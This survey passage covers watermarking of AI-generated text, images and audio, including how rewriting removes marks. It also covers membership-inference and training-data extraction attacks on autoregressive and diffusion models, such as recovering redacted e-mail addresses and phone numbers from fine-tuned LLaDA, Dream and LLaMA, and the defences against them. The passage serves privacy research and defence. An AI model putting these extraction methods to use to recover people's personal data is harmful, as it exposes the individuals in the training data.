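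Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a variant of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text for future Claude models. When several words would be suitable, the model chooses between them using a key and the last few words instead of random numbers, without favouring any fixed group of words. A detector can later check whether the choices fit the key. The company warns that the mark is weak where the model has few free choices, as in short texts, factual passages, most code and human text that Claude has only proofread, and that a complete rewrite removes it.

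Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, which has required providers to mark generated content since August 2, 2026. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic commits to machine-readable marks in every model it launches in the EU from that date.

### When the previous token is still blank

The red–green scheme needs the previous token to determine the colours. A masked diffusion model may fill the fourth blank before the third, in which case the software can't yet determine which tokens are green. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) first tried marking only tokens whose predecessor was already in place. At a 1% false-positive rate, this caught 63% of texts from LLaDA and 49% from Dream, another diffusion language model.

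Their solution uses the model's predictions for the blank. Suppose the missing word is "cat" with probability 0.7 and "dog" with probability 0.3, and "fell" is green after "cat" but red after "dog". The software adds 0.7 × $\delta$ to the logit of "fell". It also favours tokens that are likely to make the next token green. The unchanged detector caught 99% of texts from both models. Watermarking lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks from 59.4% to 56.0% for LLaDA, but only from 50.4% to 50.1% for Dream.

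Other methods also use context on both sides of a token. *LR-DWM* (2026) favours tokens that fit both the left and the right neighbour, and *DMark* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) combines two-sided context with predictions for missing words. *TIDEmark* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2026) marks a whole block at once. It scores pairs of tokens and chooses combinations with high scores, while keeping each token's probability unchanged on average over all keys. An optional "tilt" strengthens the mark but removes that guarantee.

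They compared watermarks on code completion, one of the hardest cases. Each cell gives the share of marked texts detected at a 5% false-positive rate, then the similarity to the correct code:

| Watermark | LLaDA | LLaDA 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – / 58.0 | – / 40.5 |
| Red–green, during generation | 15.0% / 55.8 | 85.6% / 40.9 |
| Red–green, after each block | 41.0% / 53.4 | 93.6% / 31.3 |
| TIDEmark, after each block | 52.1% / 55.3 | 29.8% / 39.7 |
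| TIDEmark with tilt, after each block | 82.4% / 51.9 | 92.6% / 37.3 |

With LLaDA, TIDEmark was clearly easier to detect. With LLaDA 2.1, red–green marking during generation was almost as detectable as the tilted version and did not measurably harm the code. These red–green versions determine the colours from a token's position instead of its neighbour, which avoids the ordering problem.

Luxembourg and colleagues also tested how well marks survive editing. When a fifth of the words in summaries were replaced at random, TIDEmark detected 97.5% of texts. When a fifth were deleted, it detected 70.0%, probably because deletions shift the later words into different blocks. DMark detected 82.5% after the same deletions. Once another model had rewritten the text, no method in the test detected more than 20.5%.

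### Watermarks in images and sound

An autoregressive image model can use the same red–green scheme on its image tokens, but the detector must first convert the picture back into tokens (*ClusterMark*, 2025). The conversion may return slightly different tokens, especially after blurring or compression, and one wrong token can also change the colours expected for the next token. ClusterMark therefore groups similar tokens so that a small change is less likely to alter a token's colour.

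*Autoregressive Images Watermarking through Lexical Biasing* (2025) uses a fixed green list instead of one that depends on the previous token. If the list is too short, it leaves out tokens the model needs, which lowers image quality. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) reports the same trade-off, in which a shorter list strengthens the watermark but worsens the image. Token watermarks also need a fixed vocabulary, so *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) excludes models with continuous representations, such as MAR.

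In a diffusion model, the developer can place the mark in the starting noise. Gaussian Shading, a 2024 method, uses a key to decide whether each noise value is positive or negative and draws its size at random as usual. Without the key, the marked noise looks like ordinary noise. To check a picture, the detector runs the model backwards to recover the starting noise and compares its signs with the key. Nine out of ten signs would match by chance only about 1% of the time, and an image latent has thousands of values, so the test still works when the backward run gets many of them wrong. Masked diffusion models can't carry this kind of mark because they start from identical blanks instead of noise.

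For audio, developers commonly use a separate network to add an inaudible signal to the finished recording, which works with both autoregressive and diffusion models. In 2025 Wen and colleagues tested nine published audio watermarks against 22 types of distortion, and none survived them all. A watermark is particularly hard to detect in an edited recording if only the generated part carries it, because a single replaced word lasts less than a second.

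## Privacy attacks on image models

Attacks have revealed far more about the training images of large autoregressive models than about those of diffusion models of similar quality. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Kowalczuk and colleagues identified 94.57% of the tested training images for the largest autoregressive model and at most 6.38% for any diffusion model. A clear gap remains between models of equal size, but the attacks also differ in strength and in what the attacker must know beforehand.

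### The first extractions from diffusion models

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that diffusion models can reproduce pictures from their training data. Some researchers had hoped that these models could protect privacy by producing synthetic medical images to share in place of real ones. Nasr and colleagues generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set, 175 million images in all. Images from the same prompt normally differ, so when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they flagged them as a likely copy of a training picture.

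They found 94 images that matched a training picture within a fixed pixel distance. After checking the top 1,000 candidates by eye, they reported a total of 109, although the 13 images they say they added would make it 107. Kowalczuk and colleagues cite the figure as 50, the number of copies the attack could identify without any false positives.

Most of the copied pictures (58%) were photographs of a recognisable person, and 35% carried an explicit copyright notice. Nearly all had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, but the search started from duplicated pictures, so it was unlikely to find pictures with few or no duplicates. The count was also far from complete. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 500 prompts known to trigger memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 219 for version 2.0.

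Nasr and colleagues also trained 16 diffusion models, each on half of CIFAR-10. From about a million generated images, they recovered 1,280 different training pictures, or 2.5% of the dataset. For membership inference, they used an attack that Carlini and colleagues had developed for classifiers, which trains extra models with and without each picture to learn what loss to expect in each case. It identified 71% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The share of members identified rose from 7% to nearly 100% during training as image quality improved, so comparing leakage from a good model and a mediocre one would mostly measure their difference in quality.

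At the time, diffusion models looked less private than generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. An attack extracted 301 CIFAR-10 training images from one diffusion model, twice as many as from a GAN with the same FID.

### Membership attacks on autoregressive models

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested 11 public autoregressive models and eight diffusion models, all trained on the 1.28 million labelled pictures of ImageNet. The autoregressive models came from three series. VAR generates pictures from coarse to fine, RAR generates one token at a time, and MAR uses a small diffusion module to generate each token. For every model, they tried to distinguish 10,000 training pictures from 10,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set.

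Attacks designed for language models did poorly, identifying at most 16.68% of members on the largest model, VAR-d30. They rely on how probable the model finds a picture, and a plain picture of a blue sky is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore measured how much the correct class label $c$ raises the probability of each token:

$$p(x\mid c)-p(x\mid \text{no label})$$

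Suppose the model gives the tokens of an easy new picture an average probability of 0.60 with the label and 0.55 without it. For a difficult training picture, the figures are 0.30 and 0.10. The new picture has the higher probability, but the label adds 0.20 to the training picture's probability and only 0.05 to the new one's, so the difference correctly identifies the training picture. The attack then combines the differences for all the tokens, for instance by averaging only the lowest ones.

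Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ICAS*, arrived at nearly the same score using log probabilities. They also found that as they strengthened guidance, VAR-d30's output moved closer to the training images than to the validation images. This supports the idea that the label's effect contains information about particular training examples.

The new score identified 94.57% of members on VAR-d30 and 49.80% on RAR-XXL, the largest RAR model. The VAR-d30 figure was 86.38% until February 2026, when Kowalczuk and colleagues corrected a setting that had been dropping the class label for about a tenth of the images. They tried seven published attacks on the diffusion models. The strongest, CLiD, also compares predictions with and without the condition. Its best result was 6.38%, on SiT-XL/2.

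Dataset inference showed a similar gap. It required only four images to establish that a collection had been in VAR-d30's training set, compared with about 200 for the most vulnerable diffusion models.

### Extracting pictures from a few tokens

To extract whole pictures, Kowalczuk and colleagues used the fact that an autoregressive model can continue a sequence from its beginning:

1. They fed each training picture to the model and checked in a single pass how many of its tokens the model predicted correctly.
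2. They kept the five best-predicted pictures from each of the 1,000 classes, which gave 5,000 candidates per model.
3. They gave the model the first few tokens of each candidate and had it generate the rest.
4. They counted the result as a copy if a network trained to detect copied images gave the pair a similarity of at least 0.75.

The attack recovered 698 training images from VAR-d30, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H, the largest MAR model, but none from the smaller versions. The copies looked nearly identical to the originals, though none matched token for token. With longer openings, the models began to reproduce validation images they had never trained on, so Kowalczuk and colleagues kept the openings short enough to avoid this.

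The counts are inexact. Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models*, repeated the attack with the same code and extracted 672 pictures from VAR-d30 and 75 from RAR-XXL. They explain that the original run, spread over several machines, had left out some pictures.

Many of the extracted pictures had unusual backgrounds or looked badly cropped, whereas the pictures that Stable Diffusion copied were heavily duplicated in its training data. This fits the idea that deliberate attacks expose unusual examples while ordinary prompts bring out common ones. Nasr and colleagues also found that the CIFAR-10 pictures most exposed to membership inference looked unlike the rest of the dataset.

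### Three proposed causes

Kowalczuk and colleagues give three reasons why autoregressive models might leak more:

- They output a probability for every token, which is what a membership attack needs. A diffusion model outputs only a direction for removing noise.
- They learn from many predictions each time they process a picture, whereas a diffusion model learns from one noisy version.
- Each token gives the attacker a partly separate clue. A diffusion model's predictions at different noise levels are strongly correlated, so more of them add little.

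The third effect can be large. Suppose membership raises each token's score by only 0.15 standard deviations. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attack using one token would identify about 1.5% of members, compared with 1% by guessing. If a picture had 256 tokens with independent scores, membership would raise their average by 0.15 × √256 = 2.4 standard deviations of that average, and the attack would identify about 53% of members. Real tokens depend on one another, so the true gain is smaller.

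Only the second reason concerns how much a model memorises. The other two concern how easily an attacker can detect that memorisation, so a better attack on diffusion models could reduce their privacy advantage.

The evidence for the second reason has also weakened. Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that VAR, which generates a picture in 10 steps, leaks less than RAR, which takes 256. As an example, they compare VAR-d20 with RAR-L, a model of similar size. Before the correction, the attack identified 5.95% of members on VAR-d20 and 8.66% on RAR-L. The corrected figure for VAR-d20 is 9.26%, which is higher than RAR-L's, so the example no longer supports the argument. Yu and colleagues found that coarse-to-fine models like VAR were easier to attack than the other autoregressive designs they tested.

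### Model size and training time

VAR-d30 has 2.1 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest diffusion model in the comparison and three times as many as most of the others. The table shows models of more similar size, with the best attack on each. I​t also gives the number of passes each made over ImageNet, calculated for the diffusion models from their training steps and batch sizes:

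| Model | Kind | Parameters | Epochs | FID | TPR at 1% FPR | Pictures for dataset inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAR-L | Autoregressive | 462 million | 400 | 1.70 | 8.7% | 30 |
| MAR-L | Hybrid | 478 million | 400 | 1.78 | 2.6% | 600 |
| U-ViT-H/2 | Diffusion | 501 million | 400 | 2.29 | 1.8% | 700 |
| VAR-d20 | Autoregressive | 600 million | 250 | 2.95 | 9.3% | 20 |
| SiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 675 million | 1,400 | 2.06 | 6.4% | 300 |
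| MAR-H | Hybrid | 942 million | 400 | 1.55 | 3.4% | 300 |
| RAR-XL | Autoregressive | 955 million | 400 | 1.50 | 26.1% | 20 |
| DiMR-G/2R | Diffusion | 1,056 million | 800 | 1.63 | 1.2% | 200 |

The most useful comparison is between RAR-XL, an autoregressive model, and DiMR-G/2R, a diffusion model. They are close in size and image quality, and DiMR-G/2R was trained on each image twice as many times, yet the attack identified over 20 times as many training images from RAR-XL. For RAR-L and U-ViT-H/2, which were trained for the same number of epochs, the number identified differed by a factor of five. Model size therefore can't explain the whole gap between autoregressive and diffusion models.

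Model size explains much of the headline figure. Among the autoregressive models, the correlation between size and the share of members identified was 0.93. Across all 19 models, that share had a correlation of 0.87 with size and 0.38 with being autoregressive. The share was 3.1% for the smallest VAR model and 4.3% for the smallest RAR model, both lower than for SiT-XL/2. Dataset inference still needed fewer pictures to expose these two models than to expose SiT-XL/2, with 100 for VAR and 80 for RAR.

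Yu and colleagues tested seven series of autoregressive image models with between 111 million and 3.1 billion parameters. They measured the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, for which guessing gives 0.5. Within each series it rose in a straight line with size until it approached 1. For a series called NAR, with $P$ in billions of parameters, the line was

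$$\text{AUC}=0.143P+0.517$$

A NAR model with a billion parameters would therefore score 0.66. VAR-d24, which is about that size, scored 0.96, so two autoregressive models of similar size can score very differently.

An autoregressive model can also leak very little. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes attacks on 64 copies of PixelCNN++, an older autoregressive model that predicts pixels directly, trained on CIFAR-10. At a 1% false-positive rate, only one attack did better than guessing. These models were slightly under-trained, while the diffusion models on which Nasr and colleagues identified 71% of members had reached high quality on the same dataset. The amount of training can apparently change which family leaks more.

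### One attack on both families

The best attacks on the two families work differently, so Kowalczuk and colleagues also ran the simple loss attack on all 19 models.

| Model | TPR at 1% FPR | Pictures for dataset inference |
|---|---|---|
| RAR-XXL | 5.7% | 40 |
| VAR-d30 | 5.0% | 40 |
| RAR-XL | 3.4% | 80 |
| MAR-H | 1.6% | 2,000 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 1.0% | 6,000 |
| The other seven diffusion models | 0.8–1.1% | More than 20,000 |

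The same attack rule beat random guessing on every autoregressive model and on none of the diffusion models, so the gap can't come only from the more sophisticated attack used on autoregressive models. But the test was not equally strong for both types. The autoregressive losses were exact, while each diffusion loss came from a single draw of noise at a random level, which can hide a small effect of whether an image was in the training data.

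Nasr and colleagues had already found that the attack depends heavily on the noise level. It works best at intermediate levels, because the model can restore any picture with too little noise and none with too much. Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried the attack with a well-chosen noise level and five draws, but it still identified at most 1.6% of members on any diffusion model.

On DiMR-G/2R, however, that version had an AUC of 0.46, reliably below 0.5. It tended to rate non-members as more likely to be members than the actual members, so an attacker could exploit the error by reversing the score. This may be why dataset inference on the model needed only 200 pictures with a trained classifier, which can learn to reverse a score, but 2,000 without one.

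### Stronger attacks on diffusion models

Attacks on diffusion models have improved considerably since this comparison. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, correct for the difficulty of each picture using the model's own loss at other noise levels. A hard picture has a high loss at nearby levels too, while membership lowers the loss mainly within a limited range. With $\ell$ for the logarithm of the loss, $\lambda$ for the noise level at which membership shows most, and $\lambda^-$ and $\lambda^+$ for levels on either side, the score is

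$$r(x)=\ell(x,\lambda)-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\ell(x,\lambda^-)+\ell(x,\lambda^+)\bigr)$$

Suppose a difficult training picture has values of −2.0, −2.5 and −2.4 at the three levels, and an easy new picture has −3.0, −3.2 and −3.4. The new picture has the lower loss at the middle level, so the simple attack would wrongly identify it as the training picture. The corrected scores are −0.3 for the training picture and 0 for the new one.

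Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, start from the best-fitting denoiser, which returns a weighted average of the training pictures. Earlier attacks check whether this average is close to the picture in question. But if the training set is just −1 and +1, the average for a candidate of 0 is exactly 0, although 0 isn't in the set. The attack therefore adds a second term for how widely the pictures behind the average are spread:

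$$M(x)=\|\mathbb{E}[Y]-x\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(Y)$$

Here $Y$ is a training picture sampled with those weights (omitting a scaling factor). For the candidate 0, the first term is 0 and the second is 1, which correctly marks it as a non-member. For a member, both terms approach 0 at low noise. An attacker can estimate both terms from as few as two queries.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Harder dataset |
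|---|---|---|
| Simple loss, in Joseph and Hoshen's tests | 7.4% | 2.9% (Tiny ImageNet) |
| Joseph and Hoshen | 62.3% | 12.3% (Tiny ImageNet) |
| Simple loss, in Do and Alabi's tests | 6.6% | 1.6% (ImageNet) |
| Do and Alabi | 50.8% | 15.3% (ImageNet) |

All figures are the percentage of training-set members identified at a 1% false-positive rate. On CIFAR-10, results vary about eightfold depending on the attack, which is comparable to the gaps between model families in the ImageNet comparison. The 6.38% maximum for diffusion models therefore reflects what attacks could find at the time.

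The 15.3% can't simply replace it, though, because Do and Alabi attacked a different diffusion model and took their non-members from ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected years after ImageNet. Even the simple loss attack had an AUC of 0.81 in their setup, whereas similar attacks stayed near 0.5 on Kowalczuk's diffusion models, with non-members from the original validation set. Some of the new attack's success may come from detecting which collection a picture belongs to. Running both new attacks on the eight original diffusion models would show how much of the gap remains.

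Higher figures for diffusion models often come from models fine-tuned on a small set of pictures. Joseph and Hoshen identified 98.5% of such pictures in Stable Diffusion by comparing the loss before and after fine-tuning. Their method requires the earlier version of the model and can't reveal what was in the original training set. *Noise as a Probe* (2026) describes another attack, which uses the starting noise and requires no auxiliary models. It identified up to 11.8 percentage points more of the training pictures than the best earlier attack of its type.

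*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such success rarely carries over to the original training data. The model has memorised those pictures less strongly, and compressing a picture into latents removes much of the fine detail that would reveal membership. Commercial services also return only images, not the losses or token probabilities that most attacks need. Qi and colleagues instead reword a picture's caption in several ways and check whether the service keeps producing something close to the picture. They expect a model to respond more consistently to captions it was trained on.

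### How much the attacker already knows

The contrast between 698 pictures from 5,000 attempts on VAR-d30 and 94 from 175 million images generated by Stable Diffusion is much less informative than it appears, because the attackers started with different information. Kowalczuk and colleagues needed the training picture itself, both to choose it as a candidate and to supply its first 30 tokens, so their attack on VAR-d30 shows that a model can complete a picture the attacker already has. Nasr and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion only a caption, so their attack can reveal a picture the attacker has never seen.

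Thirty tokens also cover different amounts of the image in different models. In VAR, they make up the four coarsest grids (1 + 4 + 9 + 16), which describe the layout of the whole image. In RAR, they cover less than two of the 16 rows. MAR-H received only five tokens, because longer openings produced false positives. These differences could account for some of the gap between the 698, 36 and 5 images extracted from the three models. However, VAR-d30 reproduced at least one training image from its class label alone.

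Having part of a training picture helps an attacker extract the rest from diffusion models as well. Nasr and colleagues covered the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and had a diffusion model fill in each one 5,000 times. The best reconstructions were much closer to the original when the model had trained on it. The masked diffusion models of Elgorni and Lucibello likewise rebuilt training pictures from a small share of the pictures' tokens. Kowalczuk and colleagues didn't run this kind of test on their diffusion models and relied on the earlier Stable Diffusion result instead. A fair comparison would give autoregressive and diffusion models the same part of the same picture.

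The datasets also differ in size. VAR-d30 trained for 350 epochs on 1.28 million images and reproduced 698 of them, about 0.05%. The diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 reproduced 2.5% of a much smaller dataset without being given part of an image.

### Why MAR leaks least

MAR-H and RAR-XL have almost the same size, number of epochs and FID, but the best attack identified 3.4% of members on MAR-H and 26.1% on RAR-XL. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the lower rate on MAR-H to MAR's diffusion module, which generates continuous tokens and never outputs a list of probabilities.

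Unlike RAR, MAR also hides a new random selection of tokens on each training pass. This could make individual pictures harder to memorise, as masking may do for text. Varying the token order doesn't seem to be enough, since RAR also trains on shuffled sequences and still leaks heavily. The comparison can't separate the effect of masking from that of the diffusion module or the continuous tokens.

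The attack on MAR may also have more room for improvement. Kowalczuk and colleagues raised its success on MAR-H from 2.2% to 3.4% by hiding 95% of the tokens, fixing the noise level and averaging over 64 draws of noise instead of four.

### What defences cost

Kowalczuk and colleagues tried to hide which images the models were trained on by adding random noise to the models' outputs, which for VAR and RAR meant the logits. The noise cut the share of training images identified on RAR-XL from 26% to 4.4%, but it made the generated pictures much worse. Extraction was harder to prevent. On VAR-d30, the most noise they could add without seriously harming quality protected only 93 of the 698 pictures.

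Very little noise was enough to protect MAR. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to its continuous tokens reduced membership inference to the level of guessing, with little loss of quality. The defence therefore works best on the models that are least vulnerable to begin with. It also protects a model only when people use it through a service, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the noise.

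Changing the weights avoids that weakness. Kasliwal and colleagues looked for units in the network that respond strongly to one training picture and weakly to the rest. They scored each unit by

$$\frac{a_{\max}-\bar{a}}{a_{\max}+\bar{a}}$$

where $a_{\max}$ is its strongest response to any picture and $\bar{a}$ its average response to the others. A unit with values of 9 and 1 scores 0.8, while one that responds equally to everything scores 0. They then halved the weights of the highest-scoring units:

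| Model | Share of units changed | Pictures extracted | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | 10% | 672 → 110 | 1.97 → 2.58 |
| RAR-XXL | 5% | 75 → 26 | 1.48 → 5.12 |

VAR-d30 lost most of its extractable images with a moderate drop in quality, while RAR-XXL had a large drop in quality for a smaller reduction in extractable images. Kasliwal and colleagues measured only extraction, so the modified models could still be vulnerable to membership inference.

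Developers can also reduce leakage before or during training. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, the number of training pictures their models reproduced fell from 1,280 to 986. Differential privacy limits how much any one picture can change the weights in each update and adds noise to the updates. Do and Alabi found that it reduced the success of every attack they tried, including their own, to about the level of guessing. But when Nasr and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, their diffusion models failed to train, even with weak privacy settings.

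## Extraction and membership tests on text models

With text, as with images, autoregressive models have leaked more training data than diffusion models in direct comparisons. But most extraction tests supply only the beginning of a training passage, which suits an autoregressive model. An attacker who also has the text that follows the missing part can extract much more from a diffusion model.

### How many tries an extraction takes

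Researchers have extracted long stretches of books from autoregressive models by prompting them with a prefix. In their tests, Luo and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the probability that at least one of $n$ = 10,000 tries would reproduce it was at least $p$, which they set at 50% or 99%.

Suppose an e-mail address takes six tokens, and the model gives each one a probability of 0.25 given the earlier ones. One try succeeds with probability 0.25⁶, or about 0.00024. An attacker needs about 2,840 tries for a 50% chance of seeing the address and about 18,860 for a 99% chance. With 10,000 tries, the address counts as extractable at 50% but not at 99%.

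This is a lenient test. At the 50% threshold, an address passes if the model reproduces it once in 14,400 tries. An ordinary user would almost never see such an address, and an attacker would get thousands of wrong answers along with the right one. The counts are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often a model discloses an address in normal use.

### More sampling steps, more copying

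For masked diffusion models, Luo and colleagues proved that, under one assumption, using more steps makes exact copying more likely. If the model fills the set of blanks $\Delta_k$ at step $k$, the probability of getting the whole passage right in $N$ steps is

$$q=\prod_{k=1}^{N}\ \prod_{i\in\Delta_k}p_\theta(x_i\mid\text{text known before step }k)$$

The assumption is that additional correct context never makes the model less likely to fill a blank correctly. Splitting one step into two, without changing the order of the blanks, gives the blanks in the later half more correct context and leaves the context for the others unchanged. No factor in the product falls, so $q$ can't fall either.

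In the earlier example, "fell asleep" and "woke up" are equally likely after "the cat". If the training text is "the cat fell asleep", filling both blanks in one step reproduces it 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). Filling them one at a time raises this to 50%, because "fell" is chosen half the time and "asleep" is then certain.

The assumption can fail for unusual text. If the training text were "the cat fell up", the same model would still produce it 25% of the time in one step. With two steps, generating "fell" first would make "up" less likely. If the probability of "up" dropped to 10%, the model would reproduce the text only 5% of the time.

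The proof also covers only cases where steps are added by splitting the existing ones. With six blanks, it covers going from two steps to six but not from two to three, because with three steps the model fills the fourth blank after only two others, instead of three.

Luo and colleagues took 200 partly masked passages that a diffusion model could restore in one step more than 1% of the time. They generated each one 10,000 times with 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps and with one token per step. In practice, too, the typical success rate rose with the number of steps.

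### A matched pair of text models

Luo and colleagues also trained an autoregressive model and a masked diffusion model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same web text with the same tokenizer and settings. They then trained both for one epoch on a public archive of e-mails from the energy company Enron, and did the same with LLaDA, whose original training data isn't public.

For the test, they chose 3,000 passages containing an e-mail address and 3,000 containing a phone number, and gave each model the 100 tokens before it. They left out e-mail prompts that contained another address, because it could reveal the pattern. The table shows how many addresses and numbers were extractable with 10,000 tries:

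| Model | Sampling | Addresses, $p$ = 50% | Addresses, $p$ = 99% | Phone numbers, $p$ = 50% | Phone numbers, $p$ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 1.1 billion | One token at a time | 213 | 139 | 5 | 3 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion | One step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion | One token per step | 16 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion | One step | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion | One token per step | 179 | 122 | 23 | 17 |

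The autoregressive model leaked 13 times as many addresses as the diffusion model of the same size. The number of steps had an even larger effect for LLaDA, where generating one token per step instead of all tokens in one step raised the count 20-fold. Leakage also increased with model size, from 2 addresses for a smaller diffusion model with 170 million parameters to 10 for one with 629 million.

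Although the two models received equal training, the diffusion model was probably weaker before training on the e-mails, because diffusion models need over ten times more compute than autoregressive models to learn as much from fresh text. This may explain some of the 13-fold difference. The amount of training is also unclear. Luo and colleagues state a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, but the 15.6 billion tokens they report for the 1.1-billion-parameter model would take only about 10²⁰ FLOPs by the $6ND$ rule.

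One test for memorisation in the diffusion models compared passages from the Enron e-mails in their training data with passages from spam e-mails they hadn't trained on. The models restored the Enron passages with higher probability. But corporate e-mail also differs from spam in style, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference in probability came from memorisation.

### Training or decoding?

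Luo and colleagues describe autoregressive generation as a limiting case of diffusion, in which the model fills one blank per step in a fixed order. They suggest that it is therefore the upper limit for exact copying. This is a reasonable description of decoding, but it can't explain the difference between their two models, because the theorem applies to a single trained network run with different numbers of steps, and their two models have different weights.

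The diffusion model leaked 16 addresses while generating one token per step, so filling blanks in parallel can't explain why it leaked fewer than the autoregressive model's 213. The cause must be how the models were trained or the order in which the diffusion model fills the blanks.

Training is a plausible cause. An autoregressive model learns to predict every token of an address from the complete text before it, which is exactly what the test requires. Masked diffusion hardly ever produces such a problem. Take ten visible tokens followed by ten blanks. With a masking ratio drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of that pattern at a given place is

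$$\int_0^1 t^{10}(1-t)^{10}\,dt\approx\frac{1}{3{,}900{,}000}$$

A diffusion model nearly always learns from scattered words on both sides of a blank. Luo and colleagues suggest that random masking makes it harder to learn long unbroken passages. A prefix test may therefore miss much of what the model has memorised.

### Context on both sides

Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, tested extraction by varying which part of a passage the attacker reveals. They fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream for five epochs on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large text collection, then showed the models 50 tokens of each 100-token passage and had them fill in the rest. They did the same with 10,000 Enron messages, counting how many of the hidden e-mail addresses the models recovered.

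| Tokens revealed | Passages copied exactly, LLaDA | Passages copied exactly, Dream | Addresses recovered, LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 0.18% | 0.04% | 1.95% |
| Last 50 | 0.17% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| Middle 50 | 0.12% | 0.02% | 2.71% |
| First 25 and last 25 | 0.41% | 0.14% | 6.33% |
| 50 at random | 0.37% | 0.11% | |

With the same number of tokens, prompts that gave context at both ends extracted about two to three times as much as prompts that gave only a prefix. The passage counts are small (0.04% of 5,000 is two), so the e-mail result is stronger evidence, because 6.33% of the addresses is over 100.

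A model might guess some email addresses without having memorized them, because addresses often combine a person's name with a company's domain. Wang and Asokan therefore ran the same test on Enron messages that LLaDA hadn't trained on. LLaDA recovered 0.12% of the addresses from a prefix and 0.11% with context on both sides, so guessing explains very little of the leakage.

Revealing both ends of a passage, rather than only a prefix, made more difference as the number of revealed tokens grew. With 30 tokens revealed, LLaDA reproduced 0.14% of passages when given both ends and 0.11% when given a prefix. With 70 tokens, it reproduced 0.90% and 0.38%.

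With half the tokens revealed at random, LLaDA filled in 56% of the missing ones correctly but got only 0.37% of the passages completely right. Token accuracy is a misleading measure of extraction because many missing words are easy to guess from their neighbours, whether or not the model trained on the text.

An attacker also has to separate real addresses from invented ones. About 28% of the addresses LLaDA produced with context at both ends were real addresses from the tested training passages, compared with 34% with only a prefix. Context at both ends therefore gave the larger set of addresses, but a slightly higher share of them were false leads.

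Fine-tuning fewer weights didn't reliably reduce copying. Wang and Asokan repeated the tests with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. With context at both ends, LLaDA copied more passages under LoRA than under full fine-tuning (0.72% against 0.41%) but recovered fewer addresses (4.55% against 6.33%). The two methods used different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the weights.

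### Filling in a redacted copy

Organisations sometimes publish documents with personal details blacked out, either by choice or because a regulation or court order requires it. If a diffusion model was trained on the originals, an attacker can put blanks where the redactions are and have the model fill them in. Wang and Asokan compared this attack with two attacks on LLaMA-2-7B, an autoregressive model of similar size, after fine-tuning all the models on the Enron email dataset.

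The simplest attack supplies all the text before the address and takes the model's most likely continuation. A stronger attack generates 16 candidate addresses from the same prefix, adds the text that came after the address to each, and keeps the candidate that makes the whole passage most probable. An autoregressive model can therefore use later context too, but only to choose among addresses it has already generated.

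| Attack | LLaMA-2-7B (autoregressive) | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the address | 35.9% | 16.3% | 2.9% |
| 16 candidates, ranked with the text after it | 49.9% | 23.4% | 4.7% |
| Filling in the redacted address directly | | 40.5% | 10.8% |

When attackers had only the text before an address, LLaMA, the autoregressive model, leaked more than twice as many addresses as LLaDA and 12 times as many as Dream. LLaDA leaked more from a redacted copy of the document than LLaMA did from the preceding text alone, but LLaMA still leaked the most when its attacker could also use the text after the address. The fair comparison for an attacker with the complete redacted document is 49.9% for LLaMA and 40.5% for LLaDA.

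That comparison still isn't exact. The direct attack used one attempt per address, while the ranking attack used 16. On the other hand, the blanks gave the diffusion models the number of missing tokens. A real redaction may hide the length, so the attacker would have to try several lengths.

The two diffusion models also differed widely. LLaDA leaked almost four times as many addresses as Dream when filling redactions, but Dream leaked more phone numbers (35.8% against 28.9%). Results from a single diffusion model are therefore a poor basis for judging diffusion models in general.

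Fine-tuning caused almost all of this leakage. Before LLaDA trained on the e-mails, the same attack recovered 1.4% of addresses and 0.3% of phone numbers. After fine-tuning, LLaDA also reproduced 41.3% of phone numbers with at most two wrong tokens, which leaves an attacker few possibilities to try.

### Recovering the prompt from the answer

A diffusion model can fill in either the beginning or the end of a conversation. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on 10,000 pairs of prompts and answers, then tried to recover one from the other. Given a prompt, each model reproduced the exact training answer about 10% of the time. Given an answer, LLaDA reproduced the prompt 3.4% of the time and Dream 1.8%.

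If a company trains a model on its customers' conversations, someone who has an answer from one of them might recover the customer's question. The attack works only on conversations in the training data. The check on unseen text covered the e-mails but not these pairs of prompts and answers, so some of the prompts may have been easy to guess.

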